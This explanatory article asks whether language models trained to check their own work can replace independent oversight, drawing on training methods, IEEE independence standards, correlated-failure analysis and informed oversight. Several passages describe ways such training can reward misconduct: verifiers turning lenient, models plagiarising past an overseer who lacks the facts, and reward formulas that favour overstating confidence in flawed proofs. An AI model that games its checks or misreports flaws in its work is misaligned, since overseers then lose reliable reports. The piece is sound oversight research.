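# Can AI models trained to check their own work replace independent oversight?

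## How a model is trained to check its own work

In self-verification, a large language model produces an answer, and then the same model or a closely related one judges whether the answer is correct. Developers at first only prompted models to do this. They now also train models for it, often in the same run that teaches them to answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes such training in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on a family of models.

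Everyone who builds or relies on a model needs some way to tell its good output from its bad. Human experts are slow and expensive, and many tasks have no program that can test the output. A model that checks its own work is cheap and always available. It is harder to say whether such a model can replace outside oversight, meaning checks by people, institutions, models or programs that the model's training does not change and its developer does not fully control. The answer depends a good deal on how the model learned to check.

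### An answer and a verdict

Suppose a model is asked, "How many positive divisors does 72 have?" The right answer is 12. The model that writes out the reasoning and a final number is called the generator. A verifier then receives the question and the written solution and returns "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier is a self-verifier if it is the same model as the generator, or if it was trained from the same starting weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) in the same training process. If the generator answers 10 and the verifier approves it, this is a false accept. An answer key that lists 12 provides the ground truth, which is a correctness label that does not come from the models in training.

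Most of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-reward attempts become more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can often compute the reward by checking answers against a key or running tests.

Training a model only to solve problems does not reliably make it good at judging solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family for 1,000 steps on solving mathematics problems, then had them judge solutions by a different model. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved its judging accuracy only from 45.6% to 46.0%. Training the same model only to judge its own solutions raised its accuracy to 62.3%.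 The difference was much smaller at 7 billion parameters, where accuracy was 68.8% after training on solving and 69.5% after training on judging.

### One round of joint training

Joint training updates the generator and verifier in the same run, either at the same time or in alternation, so that each affects what the other learns from. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version called RISE.

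The model begins a round by writing eight solutions to each problem in a batch. Suppose five of its solutions to the divisor question end in 12 and three in 10. A program compares each solution's final answer with the answer key and gives the solution 1 for a match, −0.5 for a mismatch and −1 if it doesn't mark its final answer in the required way.

The next step turns some of these solutions into new tasks. A template combines the problem, the solution, and the scoring rules into a new prompt that instructs the model to write a critique and predict the score. The program has already scored the solution, so that score serves as the answer key, and nobody has to label the solutions by hand. If the model predicts −0.5 for one of the solutions ending in 10, the prediction earns full reward.

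Both kinds of attempt then go into one pool, and a single update changes the weights. In the following round the changed model writes new solutions and judges those, so the verifier always practises on the generator's current mistakes. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, write the common objective of such methods as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*),\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r_{\text{gen}}(y,y^*)+\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_{\text{ver}}(v,y,y^*)\big]\Big].$$

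Here *x* is the problem, *y\** is the answer in the key, *y* is the model's solution, *v* is its verdict, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the model with weights θ. The same weights produce both the solution and the verdict. The first reward is for the solution and the second is for the verdict.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt's reward compares with others in its group. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If right solutions earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the five right solutions above get about +0.77 each and the three wrong ones about −1.29. The update makes solutions like the right ones more likely and solutions like the wrong ones less likely.

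Unlike a solution, a verdict has only two possible values, so a model can get a lot of reward by always giving the same one. FABSVer has the model write a solution and a verdict in one pass. The reward is 1.0 when both are right, 0.5 for a right solution with a wrong verdict, 0.25 for a wrong solution with an accurate verdict, and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the model called nearly everything correct. Its verdict reward rose anyway because its solutions were improving, an effect the researchers call free-riding. The model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones only once its solutions stopped improving so quickly. *RL Tango* (2025) reports the opposite problem. Its generator was mostly wrong at the start, so the verifier labeled everything "incorrect" until the researchers gave extra weight to the rarer label. Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by filling each verification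 batch with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

### Who shares weights, and who supplies the labels

RISE and FABSVer each train one set of weights both to write solutions and to give verdicts on them, and both take the labels for the verdicts from an answer key. One of Chen and colleagues' designs does the same, but it trains the two roles at separate times, with several updates on solutions followed by a phase of updates on verdicts.

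A single model can also be trained to answer questions and verify its answers without an answer key. In *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each question 32 times, and the most frequent answer becomes the provisional label. The model then checks solutions that reached this answer, and if most of its verdicts are negative, the question is dropped from training. The model learns to verify from its own solutions, with those that reached the majority answer used as "correct" examples and those that reached the least frequent answer as "incorrect" ones. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a similar single-model system, also without outside labels, that uses the size of the majority to decide when verification should begin.

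DeepSeek-V4 falls between these cases. For tasks that software can check, DeepSeek uses rules and test cases. For other tasks, the model under training scores its own attempts against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both the answers and the scoring. Earlier methods used a separate reward model and extensive human annotation. DeepSeek reports that it now needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations" and relies on the model's own reasoning for the rest. It calls the resulting scores highly robust but gives no measurement with that claim.

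A second arrangement trains two models in alternation, a generator and a verifier. In RL Tango, the generator takes three update steps for each one the verifier takes. The verifier marks every step of a solution and then gives an overall verdict. The generator's reward combines the step marks with a check of the final answer against the answer key. The verifier's reward for correctness depends only on whether its overall verdict matches that check, so nobody labels the individual steps. The main experiments started the two models from different members of the Qwen2.5 family. A smaller test, on joining the last letters of words, used the strict form of the arrangement, in which both start from the same model, here one with 1.5 billion parameters. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) also alternates training and starts each generator from the latest verifier. The labels came first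 from mathematicians and, in the last two rounds, from votes among the model's own analyses.

The oldest and loosest arrangement trains a separate verifier on the generator's outputs. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes several sources of labels for the verifier. The final answer can be checked against an answer key. People can mark each step of the reasoning, which is laborious. Software can also estimate whether a step is correct by having a model continue from it a fixed number of times and counting the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. The method in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) needs only a small set of labelled questions. It trains a verifier on them, runs the verifier over a large unlabelled pool, and trains the generator on the solutions that the verifier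 approves with high confidence.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) notes that a generator trained against a separate, fixed verifier can raise its reward only by producing outputs the verifier already scores highly, but that if the two share weights, the reward can also rise because the verifier has become more lenient.

Where the labels come from matters at least as much as whether the generator and verifier share weights. An answer key can show that both are wrong, but a vote among the model's own answers cannot reveal a mistake the model makes consistently, and rewarding agreement makes the model more consistent. Pan and colleagues, the CoVerRL group, call this the consensus trap. When they trained a small model on votes alone, the share of attempts that received the right reward fell from about 95% to about 80%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026)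 describes a sharper failure on science questions, where the voted reward shot up and performance then declined. Using a different, stronger model as the judge avoids this self-confirmation, but *JURY-RL* (2026) warns that the judge's own biases can carry over into training.

### Better answers and grounds for trust

Verifiers serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. The first is to improve average performance, either by supplying rewards during training or by filtering answers afterwards. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, a model writes several answers to a question about an image, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. The second purpose is assurance, which means giving people grounds to trust a particular output that they cannot check themselves.

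A model's verdicts can improve its accuracy even when many of them are wrong. Chen and colleagues' small model was right only 62.3% of the time when judging another model's work. Adding its verdicts to a majority vote over its own answers still raised its accuracy on Olympiad problems from 25.8% to 27.2%.

Suppose a verifier approves 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On problems that the generator solves 60% of the time, about 83% of the approved answers are right. On harder problems, which the generator solves 10% of the time, about 26% of the approved answers are right. The verifier is a better filter on the harder problems, where it more than doubles the success rate, but its approval is no guarantee, since about three in four of the answers it approves there are wrong. Someone without an answer key can't see this difference, because the verifier labels the answers it approves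 "correct" in both cases.

Training rewards tolerate even more error. If sixteen attempts at a problem give one wrong answer four times, the right answer twice, and ten other wrong answers once each, the vote picks a wrong answer. But the ten stray attempts correctly receive low rewards, so ten of the sixteen rewards are right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) extends the idea from single problems to whole training batches, where it matters whether the errors in the voted reward share a component, because errors that pull the weights in unrelated directions tend to cancel. This cancelling doesn't help a user who receives one answer to one question.

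The usual scores for self-verification can mislead in the same way. The smallest FABSVer model solved 4.6% of the problems from a hard 2024 mathematics competition, and its verdicts on its own solutions were 91.7% accurate. A verifier that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored about 95%. The reward values also affect which solutions a model approves. Under FABSVer, if a solution has probability *p* of being right, the model's average reward is *p* for calling it correct and 0.25 + 0.25*p* for calling it incorrect. Calling it correct gives the higher average reward whenever *p* exceeds one third, so a model that maximised this reward perfectly would approve some solutions that were more likely wrong than right. The scheme sensibly puts most of the reward on solving problems, but its threshold for "correct" is a poor one for someone deciding whether to act on the answer.

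Accuracy on a fixed test measures how well a verifier judges a fixed set of answers, but training keeps changing the answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes earlier findings that such accuracy can poorly predict what happens once a model trains against the verifier. The strongest assurance would require soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects every wrong output, including outputs designed to fool it. Average accuracy on benchmark problems cannot establish soundness.

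### The argument for substitution and the objection to it

The argument for replacing outside overseers with self-verifiers is that experts cannot read every output, and unsolved problems have no answer key. Shao and colleagues consider self-verification especially important for unsolved problems. A jointly trained verifier can check every output, and it has been trained on its generator's mistakes. Pan and colleagues, in the FABSVer study, add that the verifier's verdicts help users decide when to rely on an answer. If those verdicts become accurate enough, an outside check may add little except cost and delay.

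The main objection to self-checking is that a check adds little if it comes from the same source as the answer. The generator and self-verifier start with much the same knowledge and blind spots, and joint training may change them together and reward them for the same things. Dash and colleagues point out that the answers a model produces most easily may also be the ones it judges with the most misplaced confidence. A mistake common to both roles would pass the check every time, and training would not have exposed it if the verifier's labels came from the model's own votes.

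## What makes oversight independent

A verifier can be independent of a generator in some respects and not in others. For example, an accountant may own no shares in a company but copy its stock list without counting anything, or may count every box while on the company's payroll. The objection to self-checking is therefore several objections. Five properties matter here, and people can check each separately.

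### Five properties

A verifier is most useful when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the generator. If a generator forgets to count 1 and 72 among the divisors of 72 and answers 10 instead of 12, a verifier with the same habit will approve the answer. Researchers can test for this by showing the verifier wrong answers from the generator and from other sources, then comparing how often it accepts each. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes such a test on questions about medical images. Models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even in a new session that didn't show which model had written them.

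The generator's training should also not be able to change the verifier's weights. Otherwise, a rising score may only mean that the verifier has become more lenient. Developers can check for this by keeping a frozen copy of the verifier and scoring the same answers with both versions. Shared weights do not always create this problem. The verifier in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) runs on the generator's weights, but those stay fixed, and training adjusts only added parameters, about 1% of the total.

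*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) formally analyzes a related problem, in which an agent learns its goal while it acts. In one example, the agent learns its goal by asking a parent. The mother's answer is the correct one, but the agent asks the father because he is closer. The paper defines conditions that limit an agent's power to steer what it learns in this way. But a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly violate these conditions, so designers who want to meet them must settle a great deal in advance.

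A verifier's reward should depend on the accuracy of its verdicts, not on the generator's success. The reward formula usually shows whether it does. In FABSVer, an accurate verdict earns more when the solution is right than when it is wrong, so the verifier's reward depends partly on the generator's success. RL Tango trains a separate verifier with a correctness reward that depends on the accuracy of its verdicts, regardless of whether the generator succeeds.

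A verifier that can examine the evidence separately does not have to rely on the generator's account. For example, it might run a program instead of reading the generator's claim that the program works. To test whether a verifier relies on the generator's account, one could keep an answer fixed, make the explanation around it more or less persuasive, and see whether the verdict changes.

The last property of independent oversight is that someone with no stake in approval controls it. Control includes choosing the cases, setting the pass mark and deciding who sees the results. The evidence for this property is in contracts, budgets and reporting lines, since no experiment on a model can establish it.

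### How engineers define independence

In the 2004 edition of its Standard 1012, IEEE (2005), a professional association of engineers, defines independent verification and validation of software as checking by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. A later revision (IEEE, 2025) also covers hardware and whole systems.

Technical independence means the checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own analysis tools. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to examine, by which methods and when. It reports to the developer and the program's management at the same time, without needing anyone's approval. Financial independence means the developer does not control the checkers' budget, so it cannot end an awkward inquiry by cutting funds.

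The three kinds of independence are matters of degree, and the 2004 edition describes five common forms. The "classical" form has all three in full, and regulations generally require it where a failure could cause deaths. In the "internal" form, the developer's own staff do the checking, preferably people who did not build the product. IEEE warns that these checkers may overlook an error because they share the assumptions that led the developers to miss it. It still allows this form where the benefit of the staff's knowledge of the system outweighs the loss of objectivity. A jointly trained verifier has much the same strengths and weaknesses as an internal check.

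Distance from the developer also has drawbacks. In *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, from the National Academies Press, a committee that examined the Space Shuttle's software relays the US Air Force's experience that findings take longer to reach developers when the checkers are further from the developers' daily work. The committee also describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that was managerially independent of the Shuttle program, since it answered to the center's director, but depended on the program for part of its funds.

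Managerial and financial independence together come close to putting someone with no stake in approval in control. Technical independence provides a separate view of the evidence. None of the three rules out shared errors, but the standard makes them unlikely by bringing in different people, on the assumption that those people will make different mistakes.

### Separate organisations with the same model

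In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that review by a separate organisation is not independent when both organisations use the same AI model. Suppose one company writes software with a model, and another company, with its own staff, managers and budget, uses the same model to review it. The model may overlook the flaws it tends to write.

The 2004 standard offers some protection in this case because it calls for checkers to use separate analysis tools and to test any tools they share. Ghanem's argument is harder to answer when the two companies use different models that were built from the same base model or trained on the same public code, because neither company would think of these as a shared tool.

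The argument has a mathematical form that goes back to work on software reliability in the 1980s. Let *b(x)* be the probability that the builder introduces a certain kind of flaw in task *x*, and *t(x)* the probability that the verifier misses that flaw when it is there. If chance affects the two separately on any given task, the probability that a flaw escapes both is

$$P_{\text{esc}}=\mathbb{E}[b(X)\,t(X)]=\mathbb{E}[b(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[t(X)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(b(X),t(X)\big).$$

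Multiplying the average failure rates of the builder and the verifier leaves out the covariance, which is positive when both do badly on the same tasks. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 tasks are routine and 200 are hard. The builder introduces a flaw in 5% of the routine tasks and 40% of the hard ones, for a total of 120 flaws. The verifier misses 10% of flaws in routine tasks and 60% in hard ones, or 20% on average across all tasks. Multiplying the averages predicts that 24 flaws will escape, but 52 do, because most of the flaws are in the hard tasks, where the verifier is weakest.

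Ghanem proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio, ρ, which is the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A value of 1 indicates independence. In the example, the verifier misses 43% of the builder's flaws. If the independent flaws are spread evenly over the tasks, it misses 20% of those, so ρ is about 2.2.

Two systems can make the same mistakes without sharing a model, because some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem recounts a classic experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem thinks a shared model should make this worse, because a model that tends to make a certain mistake also tends not to recognize it as one.

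Independence depends on both the builder and the verifier, so the same verifier may be independent of one builder and not of another. A human reviewer may be independent of a model at first but become less so by reading the model's verdict before forming a view. Using a verifier from a different vendor does not guarantee independence. Ghanem lists six things that a builder and a verifier can share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure, surrounding tools and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Changing vendors mostly changes the training procedure and some of the ancestry. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairing models from different families lowers the correlation of their errors but does not remove their common blind spot.

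Ghanem's central hypothesis in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is that models from one source fail together when they build, defend and test software. The paper contains no new experiment. A ρ indistinguishable from 1 for such models would refute the hypothesis. The ratio also needs to be reported with the verifier's overall miss rate, because a verifier that misses 90% of all flaws, whoever wrote them, has a ρ of 1 and is nearly useless. Ghanem wants ρ measured separately for each kind of flaw, and again whenever either model changes. In joint training the models change with every update, so a measurement from one stage is weak evidence about the next.

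Software that follows fixed rules can restore a good deal of independence. A proof checker does not share a language model's tendencies, and Ghanem prefers it to another trained model for the properties it covers. But it can only compare a product with a specification, and the specification may be wrong. Ghanem leaves three functions to people, none of which requires a person to approve every action: deciding what the system should do, taking responsibility for the result, and being able to stop the system.

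### A different model as reviewer

How much does a different model add in practice? Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, divides independence into four dimensions and tests mainly the last of them:

- Context independence: the reviewer does not see the conversation that produced the work.
- Temporal independence: it reviews the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds.
- Structural independence: it is not subordinate to the generator, a position that could encourage deference.
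- Model independence: it is a different model, usually from a different developer.

Song adds information restriction, which means the reviewer sees only the finished work, not the request behind it. The framework describes the conditions of a review, so it leaves out the reviewer's rewards and any training that might change its weights.

For the experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Reviewers searched each item three times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 900 sessions. A program matched the reported errors to the planted ones by location, keywords and type. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its reports that matched a planted error.

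| Reviewer | What the reviewer saw | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.0 |
| Claude, new session | Work only | 28.6 |
| Claude, original session | Whole conversation | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 24.0 |
| Claude, new session | Request and work | 23.8 |
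| Claude, original session, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.7 |

Song compared every other condition with a review in which Claude saw only the work, in a new session. Only the second review in the original session differed significantly, and it was worse. Using a different model did not guarantee a better review, since the small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude checking itself.

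One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4, each given only the work, together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two such reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 items where every session succeeded, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it is a different model.

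Ghanem's covariance also appears in these figures, where even models from different developers tended to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their findings had been unrelated, they would have had about 24 errors in common and found 96 between them. Instead, they had 35 in common and found 85 between them.

Claude planted the experiment's errors deliberately, so it could presumably recognise them as errors. A self-verifier is most likely to approve mistakes the model makes unknowingly, so Song's design may make same-model review look better than it is. For this reason, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) advises measuring a verifier on the generator's own wrong outputs, not on errors from another source. In the first run, Claude also wrote 20 of its 30 new-session reviews in English while the matching program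 looked for Korean keywords, which could have made same-model review look worse than it is. When Song repeated the comparison of pairs on public data from another benchmark, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage.

Claude's review in a new session did best on code, where it scored 40.7% against at most 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On the tutorials, it scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored up to 42.1%. Song conjectures that the model that wrote the code understood it better. If so, a reviewer that is familiar with the generator's work can sometimes do better than a more independent one.

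### An overseer that knows too little

Independence does not solve the informed oversight problem, which AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has written about. In this problem, an overseer trains a system by rewarding its actions, but the system learns things while working that the overseer does not know. For example, a model asked to write original stories might copy one from an obscure book, and the overseer cannot search every book ever printed to detect the copying.

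Let *U(a)* be the true value of action *a*. The overseer cannot observe this, so it rewards its own best estimate,

$$r(a)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{overseer}}[U(a)].$$

Suppose an honest but plain story is worth 6, and a polished story is worth 9 if it is original and −10 if it is copied. A model copies a polished story from a book that the overseer has no record of. The overseer assigns a 1% chance to copying, so it scores the story at 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 10, or about 8.8. This is more than an honest story would earn, so training makes copying more likely. The same thing would happen even if the overseer had its own weights, an independent budget, no stake in the outcome and errors unrelated to the model's, because none of these would give it information about the book.

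Making the overseer more intelligent does not solve the problem either, because it may still never come across the fact that matters. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* defines a stronger requirement, "ascription universality". Roughly, a question-answering system has it if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. The comparison covers whatever one could reasonably say the computation knows, including things it would not report if asked. If an overseer met this requirement, a higher reward would be good evidence that an action was better, because the system being overseen would know nothing relevant that the overseer had missed. Whether anyone can build such an overseer is an open question.

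*Informed oversight*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a more modest proposal. The overseer sees the system's thought processes as well as its action, and can then use the information the system used. But to do this, the overseer must understand how the system thinks, which is difficult. This is an argument for a self-verifier, because a verifier with the generator's weights has the same background knowledge and may be able to make sense of the generator's internal states, which would mean little to an outsider.

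Sharing weights does not give a verifier all of the generator's information, however. If the generator found the obscure book through a search during its session, a new session with the same weights will not contain that information. Giving a self-verifier Song's context independence would therefore remove the information it needs to oversee the generator, but leave the model's habitual errors in place.

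An overseer loses less independence by learning the facts if it receives them before the generator's conclusions. A reviewer needs the search log to discover the copied book, but does not need the generator's assurance that the story is original. Ghanem recommends that human reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. The same order could work for a model, which would judge the work and the raw record before reading the generator's reasoning. It would not solve the problem of evidence that only the generator can interpret.

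### What each training arrangement allows

The table below shows which of the five properties each of the three joint-training arrangements can have in principle, though a developer may achieve less. For instance, Shao and colleagues start each generator from the latest verifier, which makes the two models' errors more likely to coincide. When the generator and verifier share weights, developers can limit drift in the verifier's standard but can't rule it out. Dash and colleagues limit it by mixing examples with trusted verdicts into the verifier's training.

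The separately trained verifier does best, largely because it starts from a different model, its weights no longer change, and an outside organisation is in charge of it. These choices also make it less of a self-verifier. A developer who makes all three comes close to outside oversight but gives up some of the familiarity that made self-verification attractive.

| Property | One model with shared weights | Two models trained in alternation | Separate verifier trained on the generator's outputs |
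|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that do not coincide | Unlikely, since both roles draw on the same knowledge | Possible if the two start from different models | Possible, especially with a different model family and different training data |
| Weights the generator's training cannot change | No | Partly: the generator's updates leave the verifier's weights alone, but its outputs shape the verifier's training | Yes, once the verifier's own training has ended |
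| Rewards that do not depend on the generator succeeding | Partly: verdicts can have their own reward, but the same weights also earn the reward for solutions | Yes, if only accurate verdicts earn the verifier's reward | Yes, on the same condition |
| A separate view of the evidence | Yes, with a new session and direct access to the evidence | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
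| Control by someone with no stake in approval | Only over labels and final tests, since whoever trains the generator also trains the verifier | Partly: an outsider could set the verifier's labels and rewards, but the two models share a training run | Yes, if another organisation trains and runs the verifier |

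## What a verifier gains from being trained with the generator

An outside organisation that trains its own verifier must pay for every check, collect examples of the generator's mistakes and retrain whenever the generator changes. A jointly trained verifier is cheap enough to run on every output, trains on the generator's latest mistakes and can improve along with it. It may therefore catch more errors than a more independent check would. Suppose 500 of a generator's 10,000 outputs are wrong. Experts with time to read 200 outputs, picked at random, would catch about ten errors even if they never missed one. A self-verifier that reads every output and misses half the errors would catch 250 and approve the other 250.

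### Cost and coverage

OpenAI already checks code this way. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an automatic reviewer that reads every code change proposed within the company. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside users. The reviewer and Codex, OpenAI's code generator, use the same underlying model, which was trained for both tasks.

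Finding a fault in code often takes less work than writing the code, because the reviewer needs only a few good guesses about what might break, while the writer has to search widely for a change that works. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs in a test set using a small fraction of the tokens (units of text) that the generator had used. The test set contained only bugs that an earlier reviewing model had flagged and people had confirmed, so it left out any that the earlier model had missed.

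Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. They have no direct measure of this, so they compare how people respond to the reviewer's comments on Codex's code and on human code. Authors changed the code after 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% on changes written by people. The team concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But when the reviewer had less compute, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The comparison of responses also leaves out any flaws the reviewer did not comment on.

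Some of that silence is deliberate. Engineers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so OpenAI gave up some detections to make the comments more reliable. It wants comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{checking}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to deal with later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. A comment is worth making only if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. A reviewer that followed this rule would not report a flaw to which it assigned a 15% probability, although someone responsible for a bank's security might well want to hear about it. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee, and call the reviewer "a support tool, not a replacement for careful judgment".

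### Practice on current mistakes

A generator's mistakes change as it learns. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Early in training, agents tend to make crude mistakes that a general hint can fix. Later mistakes are subtler, and a critic trained on the early ones may give redundant or misleading advice.

Their method, ECHO, updates the agent and the critic together. The agent attempts a task, and an external reward model scores the attempt. The critic then writes several diagnoses, the agent tries again with each one, and the reward model scores the new attempts. If the score goes from *s*<sub>o</sub> to *s*<sub>r</sub>, on a scale that ends at 1, the critic earns

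$$r_c=\ln\frac{1-s_o+\eta}{1-s_r+\eta},$$

where η is a small constant. Leaving η out, a diagnosis that lifts the score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.69, while one that lifts it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.06. This gives the critic a reason to look for the last remaining faults in a good attempt.

On four benchmarks covering shopping, household tasks, science experiments and web search, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 77.9 with ECHO and 70.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning. That difference could come from having any critic at all, but when Li and colleagues froze the critic, its advice became less useful as the agent improved. ECHO's critic is rewarded when the agent does better, so its role is closer to coaching than to inspection. Improvement is measured by external scores rather than by agreement between the critic and the agent.

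*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) adds that a generator's ability to use advice also changes, so advice that was too hard to follow may later become useful. Its method alternates between updating the critic and updating the generator on tasks without checkable answers.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* more directly compares the same label-free training with and without updates to the verifier. When the verifier was frozen, its error rate rose above 0.35 as the generator changed. The model then solved 9.8% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 18.2% when the verifier kept learning. An outdated verifier was especially harmful because the system had no answer key and used the verifier's judgements to choose labels for the problems it was least sure of.

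Verification seems to need its own training, even as generators become more capable. Chen and colleagues' small model hardly improved at checking answers as it got better at generating them. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 model configurations on 31 doctoral-level problems. Those that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings). But skill at proving was only weakly related to overall skill at judging (0.21), partly because some strong provers rejected many valid proofs. The best prover, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, accepted only 53% of valid proofs. On the full benchmark, nearly all its wrongful rejections came from treating harmless omissions or choices of notation as real errors.

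### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, is the most thorough attempt to provide that training. An answer key helps little with proofs, because many have no final number to compare and faulty reasoning can still produce a correct number.

Before Shao and colleagues trained their generator to assess its own work, they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one pass. It tended to call the proof correct even when their dedicated verifier easily found flaws. Yet it could improve its proofs when it received outside feedback.

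The verifier's training began with people. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions received 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw received 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of a proof and then predict the experts' score. If the experts gave *s* and the verifier predicted *s′*, the verifier earned

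$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

provided its answer was in the required format.

This reward gives a verifier full marks for scoring a bad proof 0, even if it invents the flaw it reports. To address this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. It too learned from experts, who graded a set of the verifier's analyses. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark, so a correct score with an invented flaw could earn nothing.

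The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on problems held back from training, while the accuracy of the verifier's own scores stayed the same. The verifier had been trained to raise that quality score, so some of the increase may reflect the meta-verifier's biases rather than better analyses.

In a separate experiment, Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier in two ways and tested it on 94 proofs labeled by experts. The verifier rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs when trained with rewards for its verdicts alone, and 72.1% when its explanations were rewarded too. The gain is modest, but it was measured against the experts' labels, without a meta-verifier.

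### The price of a false claim

Shao and colleagues next trained the generator to write a proof *Y* and an assessment of it, *Z*. The verifier scored the proof, and the meta-verifier marked the assessment. With both in the required format, the reward was

$$R=0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z,\qquad R_Z=R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\,R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

Here *R*<sub>Y</sub> equals *s*, which is now the verifier's score for the proof, while *s′* is the generator's own grade.

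Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw and the verifier finds it, so *s* is 0. If the generator grades the proof 0 and explains the flaw well, its reward is 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If it grades the same proof 1, its grade is off by a full point, so the second term is also 0 and it gets no reward. The table gives the rewards for other cases, assuming full marks from the meta-verifier.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own grade | Reward |
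|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A correct proof still earns a much higher reward than a flawed proof whose flaws the generator reports, so training encourages the generator to fix any flaw it can. When it can't fix a flaw, it earns a higher reward by reporting it, as long as the verifier would have found it.

The last two rows show what happens if the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1. The generator then gets a reward of 1.00 for calling the proof perfect and only 0.76 for telling the truth. If the verifier finds such flaws with probability *q*, honesty changes the average reward by 0.24(2*q* − 1) compared with calling the proof perfect. This is positive only when the verifier catches the flaw more than half the time, so the reward formula favors false confidence about flaws that the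 verifier usually misses.

### Replacing the experts' labels

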